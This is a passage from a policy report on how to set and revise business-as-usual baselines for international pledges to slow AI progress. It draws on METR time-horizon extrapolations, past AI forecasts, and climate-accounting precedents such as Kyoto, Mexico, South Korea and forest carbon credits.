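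If a state pledges in 2027 to slow progress by a quarter, a three-month halt that its companies had already announced would account for the whole cut in the first year. To avoid crediting the pledge with that cut, reviewers should count such a pause as existing policy and include it in the BAU path, as they would any law already in force. They should also leave out the paused months when they estimate the underlying pace. They can do this only if companies publish when each pause began and ended, and whether research continued.

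## Choosing the data window and stating a range

An analyst who accepts that a trend has broken still has to decide how many years of data to fit. A long window mixes the present trend with trends that have ended, while a short one contains so few models that a single unusual release can tilt the fitted line. With METR's time horizons, three defensible windows give projections for late 2028 that span a factor of about 110.

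### How much old data to keep

The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that discarding all data from before a break is often a mistake. The earlier data bias the estimate towards the old trend, but they also reduce its noise, and when the break is small or recent, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

A simplified version of their argument takes a few lines. Suppose an analyst estimates current growth by averaging yearly readings, each with independent noise of standard deviation *s*. There are *n* readings since the break and *m* from before it, and the break changed yearly growth by *d*. If the analyst uses all the readings, the expected squared error is

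(*m*×*d* / (*m*+*n*))² + *s*² / (*m*+*n*).

The first term is the bias from the old data and the second is the remaining noise. With the recent readings alone, the error is *s*²/*n*. The longer window is better whenever

*d*² < *s*² × (1/*m* + 1/*n*).

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between average growth before and after the break. The analyst should therefore keep the old data as long as the break is smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

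The table applies this to a break of 7 points a year, about the size of the 2024 break in the ECI, and shows the typical error in the estimated growth rate. The noise of 6 points in each yearly reading is an invented figure.

| | Only data since the break | Two earlier years added |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the break | 6.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Two years after the break | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |

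After one year the old data still help slightly, but after two they do harm. In practice the analyst doesn't know the size or date of the break for certain. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest several ways to handle this, including choosing the window that would have forecast best in the past and averaging the forecasts from windows of different lengths.

### Where to start the projection

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail after a shift and traced most of the large failures to changes in a series' average level or growth rate. Errors in the finer details of the model mattered much less. A carefully built model can do worse than a crude one because it keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old average. One of their remedies, intercept correction, starts the projection from the latest observation instead of the fitted line.

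This repairs a jump but not a change of slope, which accounted for most of the old ECI trend line's error by June 2026.

Intercept correction also carries the noise in the last observation into the forecast. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes in its January table, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A projection from 320 minutes may therefore start at almost twice the true value or less than half of it.

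### METR's three doubling times

The same table gives doubling times for three windows. The longest reaches back to 2019 and relies on an older set of tasks for the earliest models. To project the horizon, the analyst multiplies the starting value by 2 for every doubling time that passes:

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days / doubling time).

A doubling time of 130.8 days gives 2.79 doublings in 365 days, or 6.9 times the starting value. The projections below start in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The last column converts hours into working time at 2,000 working hours a year.

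| Fitting window | Doubling time | After one year | After three years | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 254 hours | 6 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 1,770 hours | 11 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 28,000 hours | 14 years |

The highest projection is 4.8 times the lowest after one year, 23 times after two and 110 times after three.

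The estimate from each window is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which projects to between 600 and 6,400 hours after three years. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024, but it estimated 109 days with its old task set. From the same starting point, that projects to about 5,700 hours after three years, a fifth of the figure in the table.

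METR later cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% when it corrected its curve-fitting. The correction was smaller for older models, so it flattens the trend's slope as well as lowering its starting point. A 20% lower starting point alone would reduce every projection by a fifth and delay the fastest trend by only 29 days. But if the last point of an 18-month window falls by 20% and the first stays the same, the doubling time rises from 88.6 to about 93.5 days and the three-year projection halves, to about 14,400 hours. Opus 4.5's estimate fell by only about 8%. Doubling times for the longer windows barely changed. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg gives later fits of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

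In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. The arithmetic supports him, but the three windows give different slopes.

### Checking the windows against later results

Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 293 minutes, the three doubling times predict 6.3, 7.2 and 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours, above all three. But METR (2026) found in its March analysis that the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Removing those tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. On the private tasks, the middle window's prediction was almost exactly right. Which window predicts best therefore depends on a handful of tasks, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its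 results, often a factor of two in either direction.

The next result favoured the shortest window. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in March 2026, when even the fastest trend predicted about 13.

Companies' data on their own work provide a different check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve also describes these tasks, and the two groups are treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, which falls between METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023.

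The growth rate depends heavily on the chosen success level. The same rough fit puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. Both figures come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, but they agree with an outside estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

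Naam concludes that the charts mislead about both current ability and future growth. His case about current ability is strong, but a constant gap, however large, would not change the growth rate. His claim that the gap is widening matters more for a baseline, and the OpenAI data support it at 80% success. At 50% success, the data show slower growth than the steepest METR trend, but growth is far from stopping.

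Kinniment and colleagues have added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A baseline fitted to checkable tasks should name those tasks in its title, or readers will take it for a forecast of general research ability.

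### Turning the windows into a range

A three-year projection of "250 to 28,000 hours" reflects the uncertainty but is almost useless as a target. The range in growth rates is easier to work with. Suppose a state uses the growth rate from the middle window as its baseline and pledges to cut the growth of the time horizon, measured in doublings a year, by a quarter. If the true doubling time is 196.5 days, growth will be 33% below the baseline even if the state does nothing. If it is 88.6 days, the state has to cut growth by 49% to keep its pledge. Shortening the pledge period doesn't help, because the ratio between the growth rates is the same over one year as over three.

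A pledged cut of a quarter is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in its baseline. Even within the middle window, if the trend is at the slow end of the confidence interval, the state would record a 19% cut without doing anything.

If a planner needs one figure, averaging across windows is reasonable, but the result depends on whether they average growth rates or hours. The three growth rates average 2.9 doublings a year, which gives 2,300 hours after three years. The three hour figures average 10,000, because the fastest projection dominates the average.

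All three windows also share the assumption that growth is exponential. METR fits exponentials because they matched the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than straight lines or hyperbolas did. It rejects S-shaped curves because there is no slowdown in the data. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but one may still exist. The range should come with a note that it excludes both a plateau and further acceleration.

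Time-horizon estimates are easy to trust too much even before anyone projects them forward, and one of the original study's main authors writes that many people overstate their precision (METR, 2026). An analyst who reports 37 hours for November 2026 should also give the range of 19 to 93 hours and say which data windows produced these figures.

### How dated forecasts did

Some forecasts are old enough to compare with events. The best known is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

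The scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. When GPT-5 came out that month, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published. Models had made about half the predicted gain. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that its quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A government that had used the scenario as its baseline would have seen growth apparently cut by about 35%, although no one had acted to slow it.

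Another commenter in the same thread compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's graph, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. He could not see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year, and none did. But Naam reads METR's chart as showing a four-hour horizon for Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the graph was months too early.

The authors pushed their dates back after 2025, then moved them forward. According to thezvi, METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before had put events several months ahead of the scenario by November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as expecting an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", and adds that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

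People who declined to extrapolate made larger mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025, and their median date was 2035. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and their median date was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

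People much closer to the subject were similarly cautious in 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, thezvi reports. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2, though it would not rule out 1.3.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, is a harder case. Its median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 in early 2025 to about 2033 a year later, even though the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from one hour to 12 over the same year, faster than the trend since 2019. The forecasters weren't necessarily ignoring this data, because the question also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and time horizons on software tasks are weak evidence about robots. It is too early to check whether the forecast is right.

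| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 compute trend | Doubling every 3.4 months | About 370 times too high by GPT-3 | Extrapolated a short, steep stretch |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Rapid acceleration | About 65% of the predicted pace | Assumed an acceleration before it showed in the data |
| Forecasting panel, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 or 2035 | 2025 | Expected much slower progress than followed |
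| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up | About 2-fold at Anthropic | Expected too little acceleration |

These cases are a selection, and a different one might favour the sceptics more. Still, the 2018 trend line failed because it assumed that the pace of an exceptional period would continue for years. *AI 2027*'s forecasts were months too early, while the forecasting panel's were five to ten years too late. For a baseline of one or two years, this favours extrapolating from a recent window, but it doesn't justify adding an acceleration that the data don't yet show.

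### Whether a fitted line is evidence at all

Sceptics object that a line through past points shows that horizons doubled every few months but not why, so forecasters can't tell from it when the cause is about to disappear. In 2018, anyone who considered developers' budgets could have predicted the future of training compute better than by extending OpenAI's line.

The objection is weaker than it seems. A trend that has held through many separate releases is evidence that its causes, whatever they are, have been steady, and causes that have been steady for years usually last a while longer. Extrapolation has worked over short periods. For example, the projection from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was fairly accurate. Causal reasoning is not a safe alternative either. The forecasting panel had plenty of reasons for its mistaken belief that olympiad mathematics was far off, and Clements and Hendry's work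 indicates that models with a good account of causes also fail when the averages shift.

A causal account can help estimate how long a trend will last. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would be 125 times as large after three years, and the analyst has to ask who would pay for them. How long a recent acceleration lasts also depends on its causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. If the economists are closer to the truth, the recent slope will last only while spending keeps accelerating, but if METR is, the slope could steepen.

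An extrapolated baseline should list the two or three inputs that support it and the date by which each could run short, because the extrapolation is a guess after the earliest of those dates.

### Scenario sets

Some governments avoid choosing a window by writing several scenarios instead of one forecast. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, drew up five scenarios for AI in 2030, and it published them in April 2025. It replaced them in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*.

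Both sets use the same method. For the first, officials and more than 70 experts identified five uncertainties, such as capability and geopolitics, and defined two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The new set treats the effect on jobs and the spread of AI as separate uncertainties, making six in total, and scores each from 1 to 5.

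| Capability path to 2030 | Scenarios | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Match most people at most cognitive tasks |
| Progress takes off | Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The lower end of the scenario range has risen a long way. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints", the 2030 frontier was only slightly beyond the best systems of 2023. Reasoning models had surpassed that frontier before the government published the scenario. In the new set's slowest scenarios, progress stalls after 2028, and by then AI writes nearly all code and beats experts on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Scenario sets go out of date just as fitted lines do, but this is harder to notice because no new data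 point lands visibly outside them.

The upper end may be becoming outdated too. The June set has expert-level systems arriving from 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November round-up of revised forecasts by thezvi, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Thezvi also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

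Other sets of scenarios have a similar spread. The Centre for Future Generations published five in 2025, ranging from a plateau to a take-off. Those in between differ mainly in who controls AI and whether states cooperate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

Such sets can include futures like Slow Burn, which none of the three METR windows can produce because extrapolating from any of them assumes that the exponential continues. Scenarios also suit a department that has to check whether a plan would survive several futures, which is the British government's stated purpose for its own set. Those scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so they are close to business-as-usual paths for judging British policy, although each one includes an assumption about what other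 governments do.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios cannot supply the baseline for a pledge, because they deliberately come without likelihoods and their scale has no unit that a reviewer could measure. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Adding numbers would not be enough. Suppose an index now at 100 reaches 118 after three years if progress slows, 130 if it continues and 160 if it takes off. If a state pledges to keep growth a quarter below business as usual and the index ends at 140, it has met the pledge only if the takeoff scenario is the baseline.

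| Scenario used as the baseline | Highest index that keeps the pledge | Result at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 113.5 | Missed |
| Progress continues | 122.5 | Missed |
| Progress takes off | 145 | Kept |

The state will say that progress was accelerating and that its policy held the index down to 140, while its critics will say that progress continued at its earlier pace and the policy failed. Both accounts are consistent with the scenarios, so the parties have to choose one path, or a rule for choosing it, before the pledge period begins.

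## Fixed, recalculated and relative baselines

Parties to an agreement can decide in advance what happens to the baseline if the trend breaks. They can keep it fixed, recalculate it by a rule, or drop the forecast and compare a state with its own level in a past year or with other states. Climate negotiators have tried most of these options since the 1990s. Their experience only partly applies to AI, where a handful of developers in a few countries do most frontier development, there is no agreed unit of measurement, and the main quantities grow several-fold a year.

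### The kinds of baseline

The *Mitigation Goal Standard*, an emissions accounting standard from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, classifies targets by what governments compare their emissions with. The table follows that classification and adds comparison with untreated cases, a method from research on forest conservation.

| Baseline | What the limit refers to | Climate example | Possible AI version |
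|---|---|---|---|
| Past year | The level in a past year | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | At most ten times the 2026 level of training compute |
| Intensity | A ratio, such as emissions per unit of GDP | China's 2009 pledge | Safety research's share of a company's compute |
| Fixed BAU | A forecast that stays the same | South Korea's first Paris pledge | A quarter below a forecast published in 2026 |
| Recalculated BAU | A forecast that the parties update by a rule | Argentina's 1999 offer of a limit that would rise with GDP, which never took effect | A forecast that follows world chip sales |
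| Comparison | The later record of similar cases without the policy | Studies of forest credits | Growth at developers outside the agreement |

The GHG Protocol calls a fixed baseline "static" and a recalculated one "dynamic". To recalculate, a government replaces its forecasts of outside drivers, such as GDP, population, energy prices and weather, with the observed values and works out its limit again. A driver counts as outside only if the policies adopted to meet the pledge do not affect it. The government has to publish the list of drivers when the pledge period starts and report the new figures alongside the old ones.

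With a fixed baseline, everyone knows from the start what level the state has to reach, but the result reflects luck as well as the state's effort. A recalculated baseline separates the two, but nobody knows the final limit until the end. The GHG Protocol prefers to avoid business-as-usual forecasts and suggests that a government expecting growth promise a controlled increase from a past year, such as 5% above the 2010 level.

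Other international guidance is mostly about disclosure. A 2013 study by the OECD, the Danish Energy Agency and a UN Environment Programme centre found that business-as-usual scenarios from ten developing countries were hard to compare, partly because governments differed over which existing policies to include. In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted rules that ask each state to explain when it might update the reference figures behind its pledge.

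### Past-year targets and the Soviet collapse

The Kyoto Protocol capped industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012, usually relative to 1990 levels. Russia and Ukraine agreed not to exceed their 1990 levels. By 1997, when negotiators adopted the protocol, the Soviet economy had collapsed and both countries were already far below those levels. They could sell the unused allowances, which critics called "hot air".

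Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated the effect for the 36 countries that took part to the end. They emitted about 12.0 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in their base years and 9.7 billion in 1997. Their target, a 4% cut from the base years, allowed them 11.5 billion, so they could have raised emissions by 19% from the 1997 level and still met it. Their emissions ended up 24% below base-year levels. Without the hot air, the equivalent target would have been a 22.5% cut, and they would have missed it by only 32 million tonnes a year.

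Forecasters could not tell how large the surplus would become. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) used six scenarios and projected a combined surplus for Russia and Ukraine of between 44 million and 4.1 billion tonnes of CO₂ over the five years. Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble* later put the actual surplus at almost 7 billion allowances for Russia and 3 billion for Ukraine. Part of the difference arises because the forecasts covered only CO₂ from fossil fuels, while the allowances covered six gases.

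The choice of base year mattered too. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania picked years before 1990 in which their emissions were 15% to 17% higher than in 1990. According to Victor and colleagues, this changed Eastern Europe's combined target from 7% below 1990 levels to 3.3% above them.

Countries could also carry unused allowances into the next period. Carbon Market Watch (2012) estimated that up to 13 billion might be left over, almost three times the European Union's annual emissions. At a conference in Doha that year, governments agreed to let countries with a new target use their own surplus, and capped how many allowances each could buy from others.

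The choice of base year matters far more for AI than it did for emissions. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so moving the base year forward by one year makes the limit about five times as high. The largest training run also grows in jumps, so one exceptional model could set the limit for a decade. The GHG Protocol advises governments with fluctuating emissions to average several years, and an AI agreement could average the ten largest models.

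An AI agreement could also create hot air. If China's limit for 2027 were the 7.5 million H100e of the loose path, and export controls turned out tight, China would have 2.5 million H100e to spare. If the agreement let China carry that surplus forward, a shortage that US export controls caused in one period would loosen its limit in the next. An AI agreement should therefore let unused allowances expire.

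Intensity targets deal with this sort of shock better. China promised in 2009 to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40% to 45% from the 2005 level by 2020. If Russia's Kyoto limit had worked the same way, it would have shrunk along with the Russian economy and left a much smaller surplus.

AI has no accepted equivalent of GDP to use as the denominator of a relative baseline. A ratio within a company, such as the share of its compute that goes to safety research, is more practical. A company that promises 10% and expects its compute to triple from 100 units would plan on 30 units for safety. If compute grows fivefold instead, the same promise requires 50 units without being revised. Capabilities work would also grow, to 450 units instead of 270, so the ratio protects safety research without limiting progress. The ratio also depends on what the company labels as safety research.

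### Two BAU pledges in Mexico and South Korea

Mexico pledged under the Paris Agreement to keep its 2030 emissions 22% below business as usual, or 36% below with foreign support. Its December 2020 update kept both percentages but raised the business-as-usual projection, which weakened the pledge (Climate Action Tracker, 2021).

Greenpeace challenged the update in court and argued that it would allow another 14 million tonnes of emissions, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others*. With a 22% cut, that corresponds to a baseline about 18 million tonnes higher. Enerdata's *Mexico's updated NDC increases its GHG emissions reduction targets* gives the business-as-usual level as 991 million tonnes, so the old baseline was about 973 million.

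| Pledge without foreign support | BAU for 2030, million tonnes | Cut | Limit, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 973 | 22% | about 759 |
| 2020 | 991 | 22% | 773 |
| 2022 | 991 | 35% | 644 |

Measured against the old path, the 2020 pledge was a cut of only 20.6%. To keep the old limit, Mexico would have had to promise 23.4%. The change is small, but it was not visible in the pledged percentages. After the lawsuit, Climate Action Tracker (2022) went back to the 2016 baseline for its assessment, though the court did not order Mexico to set new targets. The Progress Playbook reports that Mexico's 2035 pledge includes an absolute range of 364 to 404 million tonnes.

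South Korea dropped its BAU target sooner. Its first pledge was 37% below a BAU level of 850.6 million tonnes, which allowed 535 million in 2030. According to Enerdata's *South Korea's updated NDC targets 24.4% GHG emissions cut*, the December 2020 pledge was 24.4% below the 2017 level of 709.1 million, which allowed 536 million, almost the same limit. The government described the new target as "more predictable and transparent" (quoted in ISIpedia's *Short introduction on South Korea's emissions*). Climate Action Tracker considers the old target already absolute in practice, because South Korea had published its BAU path in absolute figures (*South Korea*, 2021). The government strengthened the target only in late 2021, to 40% below the 2018 level.

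Both countries started with a percentage below a forecast. The main difference was that, at the first update, South Korea converted its target to a fixed number, while Mexico recalculated its forecast. For AI, a state that pledges a quarter less growth than business as usual should therefore write the resulting limit into the pledge. If an index stands at 100 and is forecast to reach 130 in three years, that limit is 122.5. The percentage can remain as an explanation, but reviewers should judge the state by the number.

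Writing down a fixed number doesn't help if the forecast behind it was wrong. South Korea's target covered a decade, but its economy's emissions change by only a few per cent a year. For frontier AI, the highest and lowest projections from three defensible fitting windows differed by a factor of 110 after three years. An absolute limit can work for a year or two, but after that it will probably be either far out of reach or no constraint.

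### Measuring the baseline afterwards

The best evidence on extrapolated baselines comes from forest conservation, where researchers have checked many of them against what happened. Conservation projects sell credits for deforestation they claim to have prevented. The number of credits depends on the difference between actual deforestation and a baseline, which projects have usually set by extrapolating past deforestation in a reference area.

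West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, studied 27 projects in six countries using a method called synthetic control. For each site, they found unprotected areas under similar pressure and weighted them so that their combined past deforestation matched the site's. They checked the match in the years just before the project began, then used deforestation in the weighted areas during the project as the baseline. They discarded five of 31 sites because the match was poor. Six of the other 26 showed some evidence of a real reduction in deforestation.

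The extrapolated baselines for the 18 projects with enough data implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. Real savings would have justified about 5.5 million, or 6.2% of that. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions. The peer-reviewed version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, covers 26 sites and reaches the same conclusion.

West and colleagues give three possible reasons for the inflated baselines. Projects may have extended alarming trends that no longer applied, they kept their baselines fixed for about ten years, and some may have exaggerated deliberately to sell more credits. An earlier study found the clearest case of a trend break in Brazil, where government policies greatly reduced Amazon deforestation after 2004. Projects that used the older rates as their baseline got credit for reductions the policies had caused.

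Later studies agree that the projects claimed too much but find more real savings. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Of these, 36 slowed deforestation, but in total the projects claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported. Without the nine largest projects, the ratio is about 4. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) found a ratio of 3.9 for 23 projects.

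The certification industry disputes such findings. Verra, which certified the projects, published *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) on its website. The critique calls the conclusions "patently unreliable" and objects that the sample is a small part of the 93 registered projects. Others in the industry argue that researchers overlook local threats. If projects were set up where forests faced unusual danger, the comparison areas would be safer to begin with, making the projects look ineffective.

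Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to support this argument. If one mattered as much as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest factor they could measure, 13 of the 23 projects would still have claimed too much. If it mattered three times as much, six would have. A hidden factor may explain the results for individual projects, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

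A baseline measured this way adjusts to a trend break without any forecast. If a recession or a new law reduces deforestation everywhere, deforestation falls in the comparison areas too. That would be a great advantage for AI policy, but frontier AI lacks suitable comparison cases.

West and colleagues used placebo tests, which repeat the calculation for untreated areas to see how often an equally large effect appears by chance. With *J* untreated cases, the smallest possible probability is 1/(*J* + 1). If one of the five best-resourced AI developers signs a pledge and the other four do not, that minimum is 1 in 5. Meeting the usual standard of 1 in 20 would take at least 19 untreated developers. The more leading states and companies an agreement includes, the fewer are left to compare them with.

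AI developers also affect each other much more than separate forests do. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, and laboratories copy each other's methods within months. If one state's pledge slows the flow of ideas abroad, the comparison cases slow down too, so the pledge appears to have achieved less than it did.

Comparisons can still be a rough check. METR estimates the recent speed-up at 1.9-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold across all developers. That difference is a reason to look for causes inside Anthropic, but it would be weak evidence for judging a pledge. Comparison groups are more promising for evaluating rules on how people use AI, because dozens of countries and thousands of firms adopt the same systems at different times.

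### Recalculating an AI baseline

The two conditional paths for Chinese computing power were a simple recalculated baseline, with American export policy as the only driver. A baseline with more drivers could also include world sales of AI chips, their price and the efficiency gains that foreign developers publish.

Updating a baseline for outside drivers works for a state whose own developers have little influence on the frontier. Few drivers are outside the influence of the United States, because American companies produce much of the algorithmic progress that drives the frontier. Suppose an index would rise 20 points a year without a pledge, and the United States cuts that to 15. If its restraint also slows the rest of the world, observers might put the outside trend at 17. Reviewers who update the baseline to 17 would then record a cut of 12% instead of the real 25%. The problem gets worse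 as AI systems do more of the research, because a limit on AI development would then directly slow a driver of the baseline.

Recalculation may also happen too often. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a government that recalculates whenever a change in a driver shifts the baseline by 5%. A quantity that grows fivefold a year gains 5% in 11 days, so a large training run finishing two weeks early would trigger a recalculation.

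A deeper objection to recalculated baselines is that a state can keep its pledge without achieving the pledge's purpose. If growth in the example index doubles from 10 points a year to 20, a recalculated baseline rises from 130 to 160, and a pledge to cut growth by a quarter allows 145. The state deserves credit for a real effort, but AI would still be more capable than the parties had expected with no pledge at all. If the aim was to give safety research or regulators time to prepare, the pledge has failed. Under a fixed baseline, the same state would be judged to have broken its pledge despite its effort. An agreement with both aims needs an absolute limit to contain the danger and a separate, recalculated baseline to judge effort.

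### How relative baselines move after a break

A relative baseline ties a state or developer to what others are doing at the same time. One option is to limit a state's share of the world's AI chips. For example, a hypothetical state owns 2 million chips and the rest of the world owns 8 million, and both stocks are expected to double each year. The state pledges to own a quarter fewer chips in two years than it otherwise would. That means 6 million chips under a fixed baseline, or 18.75% of the number everyone else owns under a relative one.

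| What happens | State's chips without effort | Fixed limit (cut needed) | Relative limit (cut needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks double each year | 8 million | 6 million (25%) | 6 million (25%) |
| All stocks triple each year | 18 million | 6 million (67%) | 13.5 million (25%) |
| All stocks grow by half each year | 4.5 million | 6 million (none) | 3.4 million (25%) |
| Only this state's growth slows | 4 million | 6 million (none) | 6 million (none) |

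The relative limit requires the same effort after any break that affects everyone. It fails in the last row, where something like an export control holds back only this state, so the state keeps its pledge without trying.

Shares also have to add up to 100%. If two states own 90% of the world's chips and both cut their share by a quarter, the rest of the world's share has to rise from 10% to 32.5%. A share pledge is therefore useful for one state or a small group, but it can't be the basis of a worldwide agreement. Shares are also hard to measure. The estimate of China's computing power earlier in this report puts its share at about 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 20%. A cut of a quarter would bring it to 10.5%, barely outside that range.

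A second option is to limit the gap to the leading model. Whether a trend break common to all developers changes the gap depends on whether the parties measure it in points or in months. Suppose instead that only the leader's pace changes. The leader stands at 160 on a capability index and a follower at 150, both gain 14 points a year, and the follower has pledged to stay at least 10 points behind. If the leader doubles its pace, it reaches 188 after a year, and the follower may double its own pace and reach 178, so the pledge would permit a race. If the leader pauses, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026, the follower has to stop as well. A limit on the gap can therefore help coordinate a slowdown that the leader has already chosen, but it can't restrain the leader.

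A regulator could also set a compute threshold as a fraction of the largest training run, instead of as a fixed number such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. The table starts from the largest listed run, 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and sets the threshold at 10% of the largest run.

| Next two years | Largest run | Threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth a year | 1.25×10²⁸ | 1.25×10²⁷ |
| Twofold growth a year | 2×10²⁷ | 2×10²⁶ |
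| Fivefold growth, plus one run ten times larger | 1.25×10²⁹ | 1.25×10²⁸ |

In the first two rows the threshold keeps pace with the frontier, so the number of models it covers should stay fairly steady. In the last row, one company's exceptional run raises the threshold to the level of its rivals' largest models, and most of those rivals escape the duty. Regulators could prevent this by basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run, or the average of several, instead of the largest. They would also have to publish the threshold in advance, perhaps once a year, because companies need to know before training whether the duty applies.

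A relative threshold suits duties that concern the frontier itself, like sharing information about new capabilities. It is poorly suited to protecting against a particular danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a bigger one. In the first row, a model just below the threshold uses 2.5 times as much compute as today's largest. If efficiency also triples each year, that model is equivalent to one trained with 22 times as much compute as today's largest.

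### Does recalculation invite gaming?

The standard objection to baselines that aren't fixed is that states will manipulate them. States have often done so in climate policy, or at least made convenient choices. Mexico's raised baseline and Eastern Europe's base years both loosened a limit without changing the headline promise.

Developers of forest projects had more freedom. They chose their own reference areas, which were easier to reach than the project areas and lost about 1.7 times as much forest as matched areas. They could also choose among several approved methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for many projects, another approved method or other settings would have given a more believable estimate. They attribute most of the excess to models that projected deforestation, though they consider the exact split very uncertain.

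However, none of these baselines moved by a rule the parties agreed in advance. Mexico replaced its forecast when it chose to, and the forest projects inflated baselines that then stayed fixed for years. A state can also manipulate a fixed baseline when it draws it up. The GHG Protocol lists this as a disadvantage of fixed baselines, because a government that can't adjust its forecast later has a reason to start with a generous one. The objection is therefore mainly about discretion, and it applies to both fixed and recalculated baselines.

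A rule removes much of that discretion if it covers every driver. Suppose a baseline of 100 depends on three drivers, and by the end of the period the first has raised it by 10%, the second has lowered it by 10% and the third has lowered it by 15%. A full update gives a baseline of 84, so a pledge to stay 25% below the baseline sets a limit of 63. If the state can choose which drivers to update, it can update only the first, which gives a baseline of 110 and a limit of 82.5. It then meets its pledge by staying just 2% below the fully updated baseline. The GHG Protocol requires governments to justify leaving out any important driver. An AI agreement should go further and require states to include every driver.

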